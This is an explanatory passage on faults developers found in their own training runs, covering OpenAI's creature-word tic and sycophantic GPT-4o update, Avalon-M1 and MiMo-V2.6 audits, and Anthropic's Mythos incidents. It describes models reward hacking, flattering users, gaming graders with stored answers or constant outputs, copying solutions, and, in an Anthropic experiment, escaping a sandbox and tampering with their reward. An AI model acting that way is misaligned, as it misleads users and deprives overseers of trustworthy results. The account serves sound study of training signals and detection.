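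## What developers found in their own training runs

Several companies have described faults they found during full-scale training or after releasing a model. These cases involve real products and mostly much larger models than the experiments on reward errors. But the companies reported the cases themselves and chose which to publish. They rarely trained a matching model without the fault, and they could not report faults that nobody noticed. The accounts therefore help explain how developers discover bad training signals, but not how common those signals are.

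### Creature words in ChatGPT

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces a habit OpenAI's models had of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. No evaluation score dropped and no training metric jumped. One "little goblin" is harmless, so someone grading answers one at a time would have little reason to object, and the habit became obvious only across many answers.

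In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

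The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where they occurred. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

The playful instructions explained part of this pattern, but not why the words increased from model to model. OpenAI therefore examined the rewards, using Codex, its coding agent, to help compare RL training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

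Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks both prompt mentions of creatures and earn higher rewards. But it does not show whether the higher rewards were for the words themselves or for a playful style that often came with them. Either way, training would have made the words more common. The account does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in reward, so the strength of the preference is unclear.

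### How the habit reached the next model

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a word more likely in one can also make it more likely in the other.

The habit could also spread through reused training data. Developers often train a model to imitate outputs from earlier models. If some of those outputs contain a verbal tic, the new model learns it even if it never receives the original reward. Its own outputs may then become examples for further training. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data it had used to train GPT-5.5 by imitation. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found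 that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4's answers fell. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed this when testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, where OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit.

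The comparison of rewards is good evidence that the Nerdy reward encouraged the words. Reused data plausibly played a role too, but this is less certain because the account does not include a test that changed only the data. Either way, removing the feature from the product did not remove its effect on the next model. This fault was unusually easy to trace because anyone can count the word "goblin". A slight bias in a model's advice would be much harder to search for.

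### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests.

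The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. The combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, which use prepared test sets. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare the results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

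One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that look good singly can fail together. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer one point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.4 points towards flattery:

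| Changes included | Candid answer's lead over the flattering one |
|---|---|
| None | +1.0 |
| Any one | +0.6 |
| Any two | +0.2 |
| All three | −0.2 |

An engineer who tested each change separately would find that training still favoured candour, because only the full combination reverses the preference. OpenAI did not publish figures like these or report retraining the model without one of the changes, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

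This case counts against relying on component checks alone. The ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked, and every change had passed its own test. A developer had to test the combined model to see the full effect, and the people who came closest to noticing the problem did so by talking to the model.

The usual end-to-end tests also failed, partly because the A/B tests included thumbs ratings, which the new reward also used. Training and evaluation therefore had the kind of correlated errors that Casper and colleagues had warned about. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and committing to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests look good.

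### Regular audits of Avalon-M1

OpenAI investigated both problems after people noticed odd behaviour. Some developers instead audit their training signals at regular intervals during a run. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe doing this while training a 120-billion-parameter language model to work as a team of up to nine agents. They used 147 *environments*, each with tasks, tools and a grader that sets the reward.

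The developers had audited the environments before training. During the run, they did so again every one to three days, each time covering between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts. They used four kinds of check:

| Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Rules that should always hold | Attempts with more than one final result, or rewards that are not finite numbers |
| Technical health | Attempts lost to software failures |
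| Suspicious actions | Commands that read the grader's files or fetch code from outside the task |
| Unusual scores | Many attempts with exactly the same score, and the three best attempts in each environment |

For the best attempts, the auditors reconstructed the submitted work and checked what it actually did. Some agents had earned high scores without building what the task asked for:

| Task | Shortcut | Score with the shortcut | Best honest score |
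|---|---|---|---|
| Write a C compiler | Store the expected outputs in a table | 1,247 | 289 |
| Write a graphics driver | Report that every graphics program is faulty | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Write a WebAssembly interpreter | Print "error" for every program | 28.74 | about 38 |

In an average score, the first two shortcuts would have looked like excellent progress. The third was easier to spot in the individual scores, because 53 of 225 attempts scored exactly 28.74.

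The compiler environment already guarded against stored answers by retesting each compiler on copies of the programs with different names and spacing. But the agent's table ignored names and spacing, so it matched all 518 copies. When the developers rewrote the programs more thoroughly, the table failed on 98.6% of them. Zarov and colleagues conclude that the complete solution is to generate new programs for every test.

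The driver's shortcut worked because 93% of the visible test cases for this function expected a failure. One general remedy is to grade such tasks with J, the measure used above for verifiers. A driver that rejects every program is right in 93% of these cases, but its J is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 because it accepts no faulty programs and rejects all valid ones. The developers also added tests to confirm that empty or constant answers score about zero.

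Over the whole run, Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. In the most widespread fault, found in 60 repositories, the environment revealed part of the reference answer, for example in an error message. The auditors first discovered many kinds of fault by examining the agents' attempts rather than by reading the code, which supports the case for on-policy audits.

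When developers closed one loophole, agents often found another. In OpenSWE, a set of programming tasks, agents could at first find the official solution in the project's version history. After the developers removed it, agents downloaded the solution from GitHub instead in 24 of the 66 attempts in one audit. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

Some faults gave honest work low scores. When an environment failed and returned a score of zero, training treated the attempt as the agent's failure. Zarov and colleagues warn that these false zeros correlate with what the agent did, so they bias learning instead of just adding noise. For example, if large programs crash a grader more often, training will discourage large programs. Some measures against cheating also blocked honest programs and had to be fixed.

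Meanwhile, the model's average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% before RL to 51.8% at step 200. A developer who tracked only this average would have thought the run was successful and missed hundreds of faults. The faults may have slowed the improvement, but Zarov and colleagues did not train a second model on the unrepaired environments, so the effect of the repairs is unknown.

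### Correcting rewards during training

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, describes a method that also corrects some rewards before the policy learns from them. Before training, an agent designed to find exploits tested the environments repeatedly until it could find no more. The developers then audited the policy's attempts throughout training.

In one example, an agent was asked to fix a bug in pytest, a tool for testing software. The agent installed a newer version of pytest and read the fix there. A copied fix can pass the tests because the code is correct, so the auditors had to examine the agent's actions to catch the shortcut.

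For most coding tasks, a separate language model compared the attempts in each group and looked for such shortcuts. When it confirmed one, it set that attempt's reward to zero. If four of 16 attempts pass the tests but one of the four copied its answer, plain mean subtraction gives the copied answer an advantage of 1 − 4/16 = +0.75. After the correction, its advantage is 0 − 3/16 = −0.19, so training discourages it.

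With this correction in place, the logged share of confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% throughout training for both MiMo-V2.6 models. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so if the figure covers all of them, 2% would be about 500 attempts per step. The figure also excludes any reward hacking that the grader missed.

The developers also compared training on code with and without this grader. Separate audits found that policies trained without it increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed input checks, and changed settings to suit the tests. Policies trained with it tended to write smaller, more precise fixes. But the grader also gave more credit to better solutions among those that passed, so *MiMo-V2.6* does not show how much of the difference came from removing rewards for cheating.

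### Rollbacks and faulty reward code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls it the company's best-aligned model so far by essentially all available measures. Most of the card's evaluations used the final version of the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later described problems that an earlier version had developed during training.

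In February 2026, developers noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers and caveats, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and resumed from a version that had not yet learned these habits. Tests of the final model could show whether the habits had returned, but not how the faulty rewards had affected the discarded version.

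Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally used the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, to determine its reward. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. It traced the problem to several configuration errors in the software that runs its environments.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an incident, disclosed by Anthropic, in which the reward code had access to about 8% of the chains of thought. The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. The Opus 4.6 system card had already disclosed a separate error that exposed far fewer training episodes. Testing final answers would be unlikely to reveal either error. Inspecting a sample of the text that the reward code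 receives would be a more direct check.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software and the review process. During the pause it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors. Automated checks alone were not enough, because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training.

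To study what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew were open to reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations, and neither did several of the company's public models.

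This comparison is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour beyond the training tasks. But the experiment used only environments with known weaknesses, so it does not show how much harm such environments would do as a small part of normal training. Anthropic believes that finding and fixing these faults is a major reason its public models behave better. Testing that belief would require a matching production run without the fixes.
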